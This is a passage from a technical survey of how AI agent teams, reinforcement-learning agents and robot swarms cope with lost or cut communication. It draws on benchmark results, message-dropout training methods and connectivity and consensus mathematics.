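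The behaviour of databases during a partition is a limited guide to how groups of AI agents will behave. The smaller side of a split Raft cluster stops committing changes because its software requires a majority of servers to store each change first. A group of language-model agents has no such rule unless a developer builds one in, so its smaller side may well carry on with whatever information it has.

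The comparison also fails because language-model agents may not meet the assumptions behind Raft's guarantees, which are that machines fail by stopping and that a working machine follows the algorithm exactly. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) observes that these agents send messages in ambiguous ordinary language and that their failures can be errors of meaning. An agent can receive a message on time, misread it and continue with confidence.

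### How language-model agents do on the standard problems

Researchers have tested language-model agents on textbook problems from distributed computing, mostly over networks that deliver every message. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Each agent exchanged messages only with its neighbours for a fixed number of rounds and then gave a final answer. A run succeeded only if the whole group was right.

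When the agents had to agree on 0 or 1, success rates ranged from 67% for Llama 4 Scout to 100% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they had to elect exactly one leader, success rates ranged from 19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three other problems were harder. In one, each agent had to join a different group from all its neighbours, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 62% of the time. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash was tested on larger networks, and its success rate fell to almost zero on all five problems with 100 agents.

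These scores are hard to interpret without a no-message baseline. In the agreement task, agents that always answer 0 would succeed every time in silence. In the leader election, each of n silent agents could volunteer with probability 1/n. The chance that exactly one does so is

(1 − 1/n)^(n−1)

which is 42% for 4 agents and 38% for 16. Claude 3.5 Haiku's groups, with all their messages, did about half as well as this lottery. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, messages were worth roughly 60 percentage points.

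Small models also struggle to agree on a number. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random starting value between 0 and 50 and let all the agents talk to each other for up to 50 rounds. The group had to settle on one of the starting values. With two small Qwen3 models and no saboteurs, groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most failed runs timed out rather than ending in agreement on a bad value. An ordinary program could solve this in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number it sees.

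A little ordinary code can also help agents agree. In a similar game, Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested 15 agents running a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In one batch of trials without saboteurs, the agents agreed in six of ten. When a filter removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before the agents saw them, they agreed in all ten. The filter comes from classical work on malicious machines, but here it helped by leaving the agents fewer numbers to choose from.

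Newer models do much better, even in larger groups. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes, although each agent could write to only two others per round. Across this game and a similar one, in which agents voted to remove each other, groups succeeded 96% of the time. When the prompts labeled each agent with the company behind its model, the agents split into factions even though every channel remained open, and success fell to 81%. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels.

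*CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) tested whether agents can pass messages along reliably. Each of 25 agents held a coded message that only one distant agent could decode, so no agent could succeed alone and a full cut would reduce the score to zero. With messages in ordinary language, GLM-5.2 scored 96% when the agents were arranged in a line and 100% in the three other arrangements. The small model gpt-oss-20b scored 0% in all four. In a version with fixed message formats, agents running gpt-oss-20b failed to act on about one message in five when arranged in a line or a ring. The network had delivered all of these messages, so the agents themselves caused a failure much like message loss.

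The tasks that need coordination according to the CALM theorem cause trouble even when agents can communicate. *Silo-Bench* (2026) includes a case in which an agent submitted its answer after receiving data from only 28 of 100 agents, which is the garbage collector's mistake of concluding too early. Mieczkowski and colleagues had teams of up to five agents, running GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, complete 20 programming jobs while free to message each other throughout. The median run had 4 failed tests when the researchers assigned the jobs in advance and 19 when the agents claimed jobs themselves, because the agents then overwrote each other's files and started jobs before the necessary earlier ones were finished.

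Few of these studies remove messages between agents. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) comes closest to cutting communication. In its experiment, 36 agents had 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Half would earn slightly more if the group chose red and half if it chose blue, but nobody earned anything unless the choice was unanimous. Agents running ChatGPT 5.6-sol played 30 games in each of six conditions.

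| Network | Agreed, with messages to neighbours | Agreed, without messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few well-connected hubs | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Small world (clusters with many shortcuts) | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Nine tight clusters of four, with single links between them | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Without messages, the agents kept 65% of their successes (51 of 78), but the share ranged from 93% in networks with hubs to zero in networks of tight clusters. Communication was only partly cut, because agents could still see their neighbours' current colours and follow the majority. In a tight cluster, most of an agent's neighbours belong to its own cluster, so an agent that follows the majority has little reason to switch even when the next cluster has chosen the other colour. With messages, agents could report what lay beyond their neighbours and propose that a whole cluster switch together.

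The six open models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, benefited so little from sending messages to neighbours that removing the messages could hardly have hurt them. When preferences were evenly split, the models agreed in one of 720 games with messages and 21 of 720 without.

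## Teams trained by reinforcement learning when messages are lost

When a language-model agent misses a message, it reads a slightly shorter prompt. The agents in most reinforcement-learning studies are much smaller neural networks whose input is a list of numbers with a fixed length. When a message is lost, the software must fill its place in that list, usually with zeros. How well the agent then acts depends on what information it lost and whether messages also went missing during its training.

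### How agents learn to communicate

*Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2020) uses a game in which a listener has to move to one of five coloured landmarks but does not know which one is the target. A speaker, which cannot move, sees the target colour and sends a message at every step. Both agents earn more reward the closer the listener is to the target.

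The messages mean nothing at first. If the speaker happens to send a certain signal when the target is red, and the listener happens to respond by moving towards the red landmark, both earn a high reward and the training algorithm makes both actions more likely. Over many repetitions, the two agents develop a code specific to their pair.

This is difficult because the speaker and listener both keep changing how they use the code. Training algorithms save effort by reusing stored experience, but a stored message may belong to a code that the speaker has since abandoned. Before reusing an experience, Ahilan and Dayan run the speaker's current policy on the old situation and replace the stored message with the one it would send now. The pair reached all five landmarks more often with this correction than without it, when they reliably reached only about four.

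Agents often learn poor codes for communicating. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) trained two agents to occupy two different goals on a grid, with each agent sending one bit per step. Larger messages made performance worse, and of the sizes tested, only a single symbol with two or three possible values reliably produced a success rate above 1%. The agents also failed to learn a version of the task that required communication because each could see only the other's goal.

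Many designers therefore decide in advance what the messages contain. The simplest choice is for each agent to send everything it observes. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) instead teach agents a small artificial language. In a hunting game, for example, a program supplies the correct description of where an agent can see prey, such as "north". The agent's network learns to produce and interpret these descriptions while it learns to earn reward. The resulting teams outperformed teams that had to develop their own language. Some of this advantage should remain when communication is cut, because learning to describe the scene also trains the part of the network that processes the agent's own observations.

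### Missing information and unfamiliar input

In *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2020), each agent's network gives every possible action a score, and incoming messages add to or subtract from these scores. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's own scores for three actions are 1.8, 0.1 and 1.2. A teammate's message adds −1, 2 and 4, so the totals are 0.8, 2.1 and 5.2, and the agent takes the third action. If zeros replace the message, the agent's own scores are unchanged and it takes the first action.

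The agent may choose badly because it lacks its teammate's information. Its own scores may also be a poor guide, because it was trained only on the totals. An agent trained without messages would have had to learn scores that work by themselves. Zeros can also resemble a real message. If teammates send their coordinates, a teammate at the centre of the map would send a row of zeros.

*Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments that help separate the effects of missing information from those of unfamiliar input. The agents share observations over an unreliable channel. Each episode has a delivery rate drawn at random between 0 and 100%, so about half of the messages arrive on average, although all of them arrive at the first step. The table gives average scores in three games for teams trained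 with QMIX, a common algorithm that jointly learns the agents' estimates of how good each action is. Higher scores are better, so −24 beats −40.

| Team | Speaker and listener | Hear and see | Foraging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with full sharing, all messages arrive | −23.9 | −23.6 | 0.68 |
| Trained with full sharing, messages go missing | −40.5 | −67.4 | 0.25 |
| Trained and tested without sharing | −24.9 | −62.2 | 0.55 |
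| Trained with randomly dropped messages, messages go missing | −25.2 | −29.2 | 0.58 |

In the foraging game, two agents with limited sight gather food on a 15-by-15 grid. A team that received every message during training kept only 37% of its score when messages were lost. A team that never shared information scored more than twice as much as that, even though it had less information. Missing information can therefore explain at most 0.13 of the 0.43 points the first team lost. At least 0.30 came from not being trained to handle missing messages.

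Messages matter more in "hear and see", where one agent knows the position of a landmark but not its own position, and the other knows both agents' positions but not the landmark's. Never sharing observations hurt performance badly here, but a team that had trained with missing messages scored −29.2 over an unreliable channel, compared with −67.4 over the same channel for the team that had not. The silent team probably scored well in the speaker and listener game because the speaker's ordinary signal is part of the game and doesn't depend on sharing observations.

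An unprepared team can do better than a silent one. With a different algorithm, independent Q-learning, the unprepared team scored −64.0 in "hear and see", compared with −114.5 for the silent team. Santos and colleagues also left out several standard games in which sharing observations gave no advantage. In one of these, a foraging game on an 8-by-8 grid, QMIX teams scored 0.971 with full sharing and 0.978 without, probably because agents on such a small grid can see enough for themselves.

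Zhang and colleagues found a worse failure in battles from the video game StarCraft. They recorded packet losses on a real wireless link under light, medium and heavy traffic, then reproduced the patterns in the game. The link lost an average of 1.5%, 8.2% and 15.6% of packets, often in bursts. Under the heaviest losses, teams using either of two established communication methods won no games on any of the four maps. About 84% of messages still arrived, so a lack of information is probably not the whole explanation.

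Hill and colleagues replaced every message with the constant 0, which removed the information without giving the agents an unfamiliar input, since 0 was one of the two values they had seen throughout training. On a 6-by-6 grid where the agents could see everything, the success rate fell from 89.4% to 88.6%. When they could see only three cells away, it fell from 31.89% to 30.26%. The teams kept 99% of their original success rate in the first case and 95% in the second.

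Coordination may still matter in the task. The messages affected what the agents did. One agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after receiving a 1. But the code had become a habit that did little to help the agents reach their goals.

### Practising with dropped messages

The best-known remedy is to drop messages on purpose during training. Kim, Cho and Sung (2019) tested this in *Message-Dropout*, using a pursuit game where six or eight agents chase two targets that move at random. The agents catch a target by blocking it on all four sides, using walls if necessary. Each agent sees three cells in each direction and sends its whole observation, a list of 147 numbers, to all the others.

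The method was partly a response to a problem separate from message loss, the difficulty of learning from many messages at once. In a team of eight, an agent's own observation is only one eighth of its input, and the network has to learn from experience which of the 1,176 numbers matter. Even when every message arrived, teams of eight trained with all their messages performed worse than teams that never communicated. More information can make a good plan harder to learn, even though in theory it cannot make the best possible plan worse.

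Training works as follows:

1. The agents play with all messages arriving. Each agent stores what it observed, the messages it received, its action, the reward, and the observation and messages that followed.
2. The algorithm picks a batch of these memories. For each teammate in each memory, it replaces the entire message with zeros with probability p. It applies the same choice to the following step, so a teammate who is silent before the action is also silent after it.
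3. It never removes the agent's own observation. When Kim and colleagues removed this as well, learning became slower than with no dropping at all.
4. It adjusts the network to predict the long-term reward of the chosen action from what remains.
5. When the agents act, they use all the messages they receive, but the software multiplies the strength of the message inputs by 1 − p. Without this step, messages would have too much influence, because the network learned with only some of them present.

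An agent with five teammates can receive any of 2⁵ = 32 combinations of their messages, so training with dropped messages resembles training 32 overlapping networks, from one that receives everything to one that works alone. Averaged over 1,000 episodes and seven training runs, results were best at a dropping rate of about 20% to 30%. At these rates, the teams caught more targets than teams trained on every message and teams that never communicated.

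Kim and colleagues then broke links after training. When a random half of the links were broken, the team trained with dropped messages did best. When all the links were broken, the team that had never used messages did best, followed by the team trained with dropped messages and then the team trained on every message.

The change in ranking makes sense because random dropping rarely produces complete silence. At a 20% drop rate, an agent with five teammates loses at least two messages in 26% of its training examples, so it gets plenty of practice with partial failure. It loses all five in only one example in 3,125 (0.2⁵). With seven teammates, it loses every message about once in 78,000 examples. Training with random dropping can therefore leave a team almost completely unprepared for a full cut, even if the team is well prepared for partial message loss.

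In their version of message dropout, Santos and colleagues varied the dropping rate at random between 0 and 100% during training. If all teammates share the same rate in a given example, an agent with five teammates loses all of their messages one time in six. This gives agents much better practice for a full cut but less practice with a working channel.

Random dropping also fails with some learning algorithms. In the foraging game, teams trained this way with two policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the agent's choices directly, scored 0.03 and 0.02, while the corresponding silent teams scored 0.31 and 0.36. Flagging the missing messages for the agent did not help.

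The damage also depends on how quickly a message goes out of date. Ahilan and Dayan found that dropping 25% of messages did little harm in their landmark game when training included the drops. They suggest that the listener learns to keep moving in the same direction when it hears nothing, since it can observe its own velocity and is usually already heading for the right landmark. The target also stays the same for the whole 25-step episode, so the speaker can try many times to get the message across. The chance of losing four messages in a row is only 0.4%. At the other loss rates they tested, the pair trained with drops again coped much better than a pair trained without them.

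Training a team with one kind of message loss may help it little when it faces another. In one StarCraft battle, a team that Zhang and colleagues trained under light message loss won 60% of games under light message loss but only 2% under heavy message loss.

### Replacing what is missing

An agent can also replace a missing message with a guess that is better than a blank. Zhang and colleagues let each agent reuse a teammate's last message for up to six steps. Training penalises abrupt changes in what an agent sends, so that old messages stay useful. It also rewards a clear gap between an agent's best and second-best actions, so that a slightly outdated message is less likely to change the agent's choice. An agent sends a new message only when it differs enough from the last one or when the time limit expires.

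The penalty made lost messages much easier to replace. Among those lost within six steps of the last delivery, 93% were nearly identical to the message the receiver already had. Teams trained with the penalty did best overall across the StarCraft maps and loss levels, although their training included no message loss. The method helps less in a long cut, because the agent discards old messages after six steps and must then act without them.

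Santos and colleagues go further and predict what each missing message would have contained. Their method, called MARO, has two parts. One network chooses actions from the observations of the whole team and learns with every observation present. Another network, with a memory of earlier steps, learns to predict how each agent's observation will change by the next step. After training, every agent carries its own copy of both:

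1. The agent fills in the observations that arrive and uses its predictions for those that don't.
2. It chooses an action from this completed list, so it never has to interpret a blank.
3. It predicts the next observations from the same list, including the parts it had to guess.
4. At the next step, it replaces predictions with real observations wherever it can. Otherwise, it continues from its guesses, and errors can build up.

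This resembles the imaginary play of Karabag and colleagues, except that MARO learns from experience how teammates behave, while imaginary play draws their actions from a plan agreed in advance.

MARO matched or beat the other methods in 22 of 24 combinations of game and learning algorithm, by the paper's count. In a task where two agents each see only one coordinate of everyone's position, it scored −145.7 with QMIX, compared with −157.2 for dropped messages and −138.6 for a perfect channel, so it avoided most of the loss without a better channel.

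MARO's clearest failure was in foraging, where it scored 0.44 with QMIX, compared with 0.58 for training with dropped messages. It did especially badly when few messages arrived, probably because its action network had never had to rely almost entirely on predictions. Dropping observations during training as well, and filling the gaps with predictions, raised the score to 0.60 but lowered the score in the two-coordinate task to −152.7. Even when predictions are generally good, an agent may still need practice in acting on those that are wrong.

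In all these tests, every agent received the full set of observations at the first step. A group that loses contact before it begins would not have them. MARO also cannot predict information that can't be inferred from the agent's past, so it can estimate where a moving teammate has probably gone but not what that teammate has just discovered.

### Changing the reward

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors*, from December 2025, combines dropped messages with a change to what training rewards. It starts with a model of the channel, called a prior, that marks each message as reliable or lost. It then estimates the mutual information between messages and actions, which is total correlation applied to just two quantities. The training reward becomes

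team reward + α · (dependence on reliable messages) − β · (dependence on lost messages)

where α and β set the strength of the two adjustments. Agents thus earn a bonus for responding to good messages and a penalty for letting bad ones affect their behaviour.

In the game of tag discussed earlier, the team trained with full messaging collapsed when messages were lost, but training with 20% of messages dropped was enough to prevent this. The team trained with drops scored 70.3 over a clear channel and 68.7 under the heaviest loss, while the new method scored 134.7 and 138.0. Neither score fell much under message loss, so the new rewards mainly made the team better at this game, with or without that loss. Most of the gain came from the penalty, which by itself raised the clear-channel score to 120.5, while the bonus alone raised it to 81.3.

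The difference in robustness appeared in larger teams:

| Nine pursuers trained with | Clear channel | Heaviest loss | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every message | 83.4 | 5.8 | 7% |
| 20% of messages dropped | 77.7 | 21.0 | 27% |
| 50% of messages dropped | 68.0 | 49.0 | 72% |
| 20% dropped and the new rewards | 78.2 | 83.2 | 106% |

Raising the dropping rate in training from 20% to 50% lowered performance by about 10 points when the channel worked and raised it by 28 when the channel mostly failed. Matching the losses in training to those in the test also helped. In a task where three agents must cover three landmarks under medium loss, the new method scored −127.6 with ordinary random dropping and −98.0 with matched losses.

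These results are suggestive at best, because the paper used a single random seed for training and scores in the tag game vary widely between episodes. Small differences, such as the apparent improvement from 78.2 to 83.2 under heavy message loss, may be noise.

### How much the messages were worth

Hill and colleagues also tested a method in which agents send each other their plans. Each agent uses a learned model to predict its next three steps, then compresses them into a 24-bit message of eight symbols, each with eight possible values. On larger grids, where agents could see only two cells away, the differences between methods were very large.

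| Method | Success on a 10-by-10 grid | Success on a 15-by-15 grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Learned one-bit messages | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| Shared plans | 99.9% | 96.5% |

An agent can visit all 100 cells of the smaller grid in little more than 100 moves, and an episode lasts 200. Two silent agents would therefore succeed most of the time if each searched the grid and stopped at the first unoccupied goal, with a fixed rule for who moves on if they meet. The score of zero without messages reflects a failure of training, and it greatly exaggerates what the messages were worth. The planning agents also had a different network, so messages may not account for all of their advantage.

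Path-finding, in which many robots have to reach their own destinations on a shared grid without colliding, has a stronger no-message baseline. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues, 2026) compared communicating agents with several others, including MAPF-GPT, which uses no messages and was trained on about a billion examples of good moves. In tests with up to 256 agents, the new model outperformed the existing learned methods overall. It has about 3 million parameters, while the version of MAPF-GPT tested has 85 million. Communication can apparently make up for a much smaller network, though the two models also differ in design and training data.

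Both models learned by imitating a central planner that sees the whole map, not by reinforcement learning. Training adjusted the communicating agents' messages according to whether neighbours who received them chose the planner's moves, without prescribing what the messages should contain.

Before every move, the agents exchange four rounds of messages with up to 12 neighbours within five cells. The number of rounds limits what they can learn from each other. All agents begin with the same message, so in the first round an agent learns nothing about what its neighbours have observed. In the second round, it receives its neighbours' information. In the third, it can learn about their neighbours, and in the fourth about agents one step further, up to 15 cells away.

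With only one round, an agent would therefore have to choose its move without hearing about its neighbours' observations or plans. With two, it would hear from them but could not learn how they had responded to its own message, so two robots at opposite ends of a narrow corridor might both wait or both go. Stopping early would be especially risky for a model trained with four rounds, because only the moves it chose after the fourth were scored in training. Cutting the exchange short can thus leave an agent with both missing information and unfamiliar input, even if every message sent arrives intact.

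### Training language models as teams

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, argued in August 2025 that developers will train language models to work as teams. Whether this would make the models rely more on messages probably depends on how reliably messages arrive during training. If every message arrives, training does not reward a model for staying useful when its teammates stop sending them. The model might learn to leave certain checks to a teammate, or to use abbreviations that only its usual partners understand. If training includes long periods without messages as well as occasional lost ones, the model could learn when to wait and when to continue alone.

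The experiments above are weak evidence about language models because they all trained small networks from scratch. A language model already has broad abilities before it joins a team, and it was trained on texts of every length, so a missing message is not unusual input. It is less likely to fail the way the StarCraft teams did, but it could still fail by waiting for a reply or by assuming that a silent teammate has done its part.

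A retained share would not be enough to tell whether team training had made a model more dependent. Suppose a model scores 40 alone and 50 in a team before team training, and 40 alone and 80 in a team afterward. Its retained share after a full cut falls from 80% to 50%, even though it does just as well alone. To detect a loss of independence, developers would have to test the same model alone before and after team training.

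## Robot swarms with weak or broken radio links

The number of messages lost in a robot swarm depends mainly on where the robots are, whereas researchers chose it in most of the training experiments above. *Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics* (2025) treats communication as part of a swarm's motion, because messages affect where the robots go, and their new positions determine which of them can exchange messages next.

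Swarm robots are usually simple and cheap, as *Consensus in the weighted voter model with noise-free and noisy observations* notes, and short-range signals suit them. The Kilobot, a small robot common in swarm research, moves at about 1 cm per second and sends nine-byte infrared messages about 10 cm. If 100 robots shared one long-range radio frequency, each could transmit at most 1% of the time without interrupting another. With a short range, robots that are far apart can transmit at the same time. A robot that communicates only with its neighbours also doesn't need information about the swarm's size. However, messages have to pass from neighbour to neighbour, and a gap wider than the signal's range stops them.

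### When the network breaks up

Suppose that n robots stand at random places in a square with sides of length 1, and that any two within distance r of each other can communicate. A robot away from the edges has nπr² neighbours on average, and the chance that it has none is about e^(−nπr²). The average number of stranded robots is therefore about n·e^(−nπr²), which equals 1 when

r = √(ln n ÷ (πn))

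For 100 robots this range is 0.12, or 12 metres in a field 100 metres wide.

A swarm is connected if a message can get from any robot to any other by passing between neighbours. In large swarms, as Penrose proves in *Connectivity of soft random geometric graphs* (2013), stranded robots are the main obstacle to this. If no robot is alone, the whole swarm is almost certainly connected. The chance of a connected swarm approaches

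exp(−e^(−b)), where b = nπr² − ln n

For 100 robots, the formulas give these values:

| Range | Average neighbours | Average number of stranded robots | Chance that the swarm is connected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.12 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.10 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 1% |

The network breaks up quickly because the number of stranded robots grows exponentially as the average number of neighbours falls. Shortening the radio range by a third, from 0.15 to 0.10, multiplies the number of stranded robots by about 50.

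These figures are too optimistic for a swarm of only 100, because a robot beside a wall has about half as many neighbours as one in the middle. When the calculation includes the edges, about two robots are stranded at a range of 0.12, and the chance of a connected swarm is closer to 10% than 37%. A designer would need a longer range than the formula gives.

How much of a swarm stays connected below the threshold depends on its size. According to *When less is more* (Talamali, Saha and colleagues, 2021), robots need about 4.5 neighbours on average before a large connected cluster forms. A swarm of 10,000 has 9.2 neighbours per robot at its threshold, so its radio range can shrink by about 30% before the main cluster breaks up, and until then it loses mostly stragglers. A swarm of 100 has 4.6 neighbours per robot at its threshold, so it starts to lose single robots at about the same range at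 which its main cluster breaks up.

Dead links have the same effect as a shorter range. If each link within range works with probability p, nπr²p replaces nπr² in the formula, as long as p is not very small. When half the links are dead, 100 robots need a range of 0.17 to be as well connected as they would be at 0.12 with every link working. This applies to links that stay dead, such as those blocked by a wall. If a link drops only some messages, a message can still get through if the sender repeats it.

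Movement can also make up for missing links, since a robot can pick up information in one place and pass it on in another. In *Morphological computation and decentralized learning in a swarm of sterically interacting robots* (2021), only a small and constantly changing fraction of the robots could communicate at any moment. The swarm still learned to gather in the light, and about 40% of the robots ended up in a lit region that covered 6% of the area. Brief meetings were therefore enough for learning, although this result alone doesn't show how well the robots would have learned without them.

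### How a lost link slows agreement

A swarm can stay connected and still become much slower. Suppose that ten robots have each measured the temperature and want to know the average. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse a rule in which each robot keeps moving its number towards those of its neighbours:

rate of change of xᵢ = sum over neighbours j of (xⱼ − xᵢ)

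If the links work in both directions and the network is connected, every robot's number approaches the average of all the starting values, even though no robot has the full list.

How quickly a swarm agrees depends on its network's graph Laplacian, a table with one row and one column per robot. The diagonal holds each robot's number of neighbours, and the other entries are −1 where two robots share a link and 0 where they don't. Any disagreement is a mixture of patterns, such as "high on one side, low on the other", that fade independently. The Laplacian's eigenvalues are the rates at which these patterns fade. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0 and belongs to the pattern in which every robot agrees. The second-smallest is the rate of the slowest-fading disagreement, so it determines how long the swarm takes to agree.

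In a ring of n robots, each robot is linked to its two neighbors. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give the ring's eigenvalues as 2 − 2cos(2πk/n), so for ten robots the second-smallest is 2 − 2cos(36°) = 0.38. Cutting one link turns the ring into a line, whose second-smallest eigenvalue is 2 − 2cos(π/n), or 0.10 for ten robots.

| Ten robots | Second-smallest eigenvalue | Time for the slowest disagreement to fall to 1% |
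| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete ring | 0.38 | 12 |
| One link cut | 0.10 | 47 |
| Two links cut | 0 | Never |

Losing one of the ten links in the ring makes agreement about four times slower, because the ring becomes a line and information can no longer take the shorter way around. If all ten robots were in direct contact, the eigenvalue would be 10, and losing one of the 45 links would lower it only to 8. The arrangement of links also matters. In *Ultrafast Consensus in Small-World Networks*, Olfati-Saber raised the eigenvalue of some networks 1,000-fold or more by rearranging their links without adding any. The gain comes from shortcuts between distant parts of the network, which robots with a 10 cm range cannot form.

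When a second link fails, the swarm splits, and each part settles on its own average. If five robots on one side measured 18 degrees and five on the other measured 22, the two parts end up at 18 and 22 instead of 20. The robots cannot detect the split from how quickly they agree. For a line of five robots, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 2 − 2cos(36°), the same as for the intact ring of ten, so each half agrees as quickly as the intact swarm did.

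Whether the split matters depends on why the readings differed. Suppose instead that the temperature is the same everywhere and each robot's thermometer has a typical error of 1 degree. The average of 50 readings then has a typical error of 0.14 degrees, and the average of 25 has one of 0.20. Splitting the swarm in half adds only 0.06 degrees of error, whereas cutting every link leaves each robot with its own error of 1 degree, about seven times that of the whole swarm's average.

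A radio link that fails in only one direction can do more harm than one that fails completely. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that if one robot never changes its value, all the others end up agreeing with it. A robot whose receiver has failed but whose transmitter still works behaves this way, so if its thermometer is faulty, the whole swarm could settle on the wrong temperature.

### When a shorter range works better

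Faster agreement is not always an advantage, as Talamali and colleagues found with 50 Kilobots in an arena one metre square. The robots had to agree on the best of several sites, each with a quality between 0 and 1. A system of cameras and a computer supplied the simulated sites and told the robots where they were. The robots followed these rules:

1. Each robot remembers one site and its own estimate of that site's quality, with a typical error of 0.1.
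2. Twice a second, it broadcasts a vote for the site with a probability equal to the estimated quality, so better sites receive more votes. The vote gives the location but not the quality.
3. Every two seconds, it reads one vote from a neighbour. If the vote names a different site, the robot drops its opinion, stops voting and sets off to measure that site for itself.
4. On the way, it changes its destination whenever a newer vote names another site. It starts voting again only when it has reached a site and measured it.
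5. A robot that wanders across a better site may switch to that one.

At the start, every robot favoured a site of quality 0.6. Then a site of quality 0.8 appeared. The swarm counted as having adapted if, on average over the last ten minutes, at least 80% of the robots favoured the new site. With a communication range of 10 cm, it adapted in all 100 simulations and all six runs with real robots. When every robot could receive messages from every other, the swarm did not adapt reliably. In simpler simulations with sites of quality 0.7 and 0.8, no fully connected swarm of more than ten robots adapted.

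This happens because a robot reads only one vote at a time. If one robot has found the new site and the other 49 still favour the old one, that robot's vote reaches all the others but competes with dozens of other votes. A robot that reads it may need most of a minute to reach the new site. In that time it reads perhaps 20 more votes, nearly all for the old site, and turns back. With a 10 cm range, it meets few other robots on the way and is much more likely to arrive.

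Talamali and colleagues also describe this competition mathematically. In the simplest version of their model, robots switch sites as soon as they read a vote. Let m robots favour the new site and M the old one, and let c measure how often two robots come within range. Then, per unit of time,

robots won by the new site = 0.8 · m · cM ÷ (1 + cM)

robots lost to the old site = 0.6 · M · cm ÷ (1 + cm)

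The fractions level off as c rises, because each listener has more votes to choose from. With one robot for the new site and 49 for the old, the rates are:

| Contact rate c | Won by the new site | Lost to the old site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 2.7 |

When contact is rare, the new site gains four robots for every three it loses, matching the ratio of the two sites' qualities. Increasing the communication range tenfold makes contact 100 times as frequent, and the new site then loses about four robots for each one it gains. The robot that discovered the new site can recruit only a limited number of others at a time, but nearly all of the 49 others can now recruit it back to the old site.

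News spread slowly when the communication range was very short, and the swarm adapted fastest at an intermediate range. When communication was cut completely, robots with perfect sensors still adapted every time, and faster than they did at any range with messages, because each could find and recognise the best site alone. Robots with noisy sensors could not reach the 80% mark without messages, which let the swarm filter out measurement errors. For example, if two sites have qualities of 0.7 and 0.8 and each measurement has a typical error of 0.1, a robot that measures each site once will rank them wrongly about 24% of the time.

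The University of Sheffield's press release about the experiment, *Less chat can help robots make better decisions*, credits it with disproving the theory that more connections always make information exchange more effective. That is true only in a limited sense. In the paper's simulations, when news spread at all, it spread fastest in fully connected swarms, but the majority usually suppressed it first. Results were similar when robots counted all their neighbours' votes instead of using one random vote, so the effect is not limited to one voting rule. It does depend on voting, because robots with accurate sensors could instead send the measured quality along with the location and adopt the best site reported, and a long range would then help them. Talamali and colleagues avoided this method because a single mistaken measurement could spread through the whole swarm.

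A robot swarm can still reach agreement when some of its members send no signals. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026) analyses recordings of 100 Kilobots, some of them silent, choosing between two identical sites. The swarm stayed undecided for a long time and then settled firmly on one site. Because the sites were equally good, the recordings don't show whether the swarm could still pick the better of two unequal sites.

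### Avoiding collisions when messages drop out

Robots that share a floor have less time to wait for messages. Koirala and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, trained simulated robots to reach separate goals without hitting each other. Each robot knows its own goal but sees only its nearest neighbour. At every step, it sends a learned message based on what it sees. It also combines the messages it receives, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. A neural network then turns random numbers into a short sequence of moves. The robot makes the first move and starts its next plan from the rest.

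Koirala and Campbell tested message loss by switching off all communication for 50%, 75% or 95% of the steps, without telling the robots in advance. They ran 50 episodes with four robots at each level. The share of robots that reached their goals without a collision fell smoothly as losses increased. In the example runs, all the robots reached their goals at 75% loss, but only one did at 95%.

The robots coped with long silences because they could keep following the plan they had made when they last received messages. If the silent steps are scattered at random, a robot waits an average of 4 steps for the next message at 75% loss and 20 steps at 95%. A four-step-old plan is probably still usable, but after 20 steps the other robots may be in completely different places. Although training included no random message loss, it did include planning without messages, so silence was not the kind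 of unfamiliar input that ruined the StarCraft teams.

Without any communication, the results were much worse:

| Method | Success with 4 robots | Success with 8 robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method, with messages | 97% | 92% |
| Same method without messages | 31% | 52% |
| Simpler imitation of the expert, without messages | 62% | 48% |
| Expert that sees every robot | 100% | 98% |

With four robots, the method without messages had only 32% of the full method's success rate, a loss of 66 percentage points. But the simpler design without messages did twice as well, so the lack of messages can account for at most 35 of those points. The scores for eight robots are less certain, because the methods without messages varied by more than ten points between runs.

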